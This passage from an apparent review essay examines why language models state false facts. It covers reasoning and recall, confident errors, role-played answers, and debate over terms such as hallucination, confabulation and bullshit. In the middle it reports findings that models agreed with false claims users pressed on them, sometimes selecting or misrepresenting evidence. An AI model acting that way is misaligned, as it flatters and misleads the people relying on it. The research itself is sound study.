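Reasoning helps mainly with facts the model has stored. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the models could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they did not appear to have stored. Reasoning should therefore correct more of the errors caused by competing associations than of those caused by missing facts. The results from Hu and colleagues' scientist questions support this only partly, since more reasoning helped some models much more than others.

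In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning helps with simple factual questions. They replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of difficult questions still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, so part of the benefit comes from extra computation alone. Another part comes from recalling related facts. The model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but the right one after it listed the earlier kings.

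Gekhman and colleagues compare this to spreading activation, the process that causes false memories in activation-monitoring theory. Recalling related facts may mislead models too. Final answers were right 41.4% of the time when the reasoning contained no false facts and 26.4% of the time when it contained at least one. On an easier set of questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably cause both false facts in the reasoning and wrong final answers, and the difference was smaller when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

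Reasoning can also make the remaining errors look more confident. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2% to 11% but led to fewer neutral answers. They read 240 responses in which two models supported a false claim, and found uncertainty expressed in the reasoning for 57% of them. A user who sees only the final answer could miss that uncertainty.

Later training can improve recall as well. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, taught models to make better use of their stored knowledge. Training a model to decline questions it cannot answer may do less to prevent errors that come from learned associations. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated these errors from those with no basis in stored knowledge,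 and argue that errors of association look much like correct recall inside the model. If so, a model that declines when its internal signals are weak will avoid many errors about missing facts but continue to make errors of association.

There is only indirect evidence on whether search is the best remedy for missing facts, though it ought to be. Kim and colleagues tested three methods of supplying outside knowledge, which corrected only about 20% of the errors that no rewording could fix and a larger share of those that rewording could fix. If search mainly fills gaps, one would expect the opposite. The added text may often have lacked the necessary fact. The experiments also used two small models and not the search tools of current chatbots, so it is unclear which errors live search removes.

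### Answers given in a role

A person with a false memory believes it, but a language model can produce a false statement because it fits a role. A model writing dialogue for a character who thinks the earth is flat will give "flat" a high probability, even if it would answer a geography question correctly. Role-playing may also shape some ordinary answers, because chatbots learn to play a helpful assistant, and agreeing with the user can be part of that role.

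Sathyanathan and colleagues found that models agreed with claims more often when users expressed them more strongly, whether the claims were true or false. When users demanded an article supporting a false claim, models with reasoning turned on failed to challenge it 37% to 70% of the time. In 43% of the failures the researchers read, the model had selected or misrepresented evidence to support the claim, which looks more like compliance than misremembering.

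Role-playing could also explain some of the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found on facts the models knew, since one of their prompts was a message from a child asking for help with a school project. A model might answer such a message less carefully because careless answers suit the setting. Role-playing is less likely to explain the errors that remained when the researchers told models to be meticulously accurate.

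Researchers can partly separate errors that resemble false memories from errors that depend on the model's role or the user's views. They can ask the same question in several roles, without revealing what the user thinks, and check whether the model relies on its answer in other tasks. An error that appears in only one role is less likely to resemble a false memory. The implanted facts that models used in unrelated tasks and defended in arguments are more likely to. But high confidence alone does not show that a model believes a claim in any sense, so the link between confidence and belief in humans does not carry over to models.

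### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

The dispute over what to call these errors is partly about their cause. Berberette and colleagues cite Smith and colleagues' argument that "hallucination" wrongly implies that models perceive things, and that "confabulation" is a better word. "Confabulation" implies that the fault lies in memory and that the model is filling a gap.

Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term because they think confabulation describes only errors where the knowledge is missing or inaccessible. Their argument is somewhat persuasive, since many errors occur even when a model has learned the right answer. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses the psychological terms more loosely, presenting confabulation and source amnesia as aids to explanation without claiming that models and people work the same way.

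The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech produced without concern for whether it is true. People who apply the term to chatbots blame the goal of training rather than perception or memory. Next-word prediction favors likely text, true or not, and scoring that rewards guessing adds to the problem. On this view, a model's correct answers are bullshit too, because it produces them in the same way. The main difficulty with this view is that some models have internal signals for whether a name is familiar, and these signals affect whether they answer. Their answers therefore depend at least partly on what they have learned, which is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to truth.

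None of these names fits an overshadowing error well. A model that credits Rossini with Paisiello's opera has not perceived anything, may have no gap in its knowledge, and may name the right composer when the question describes the opera differently.
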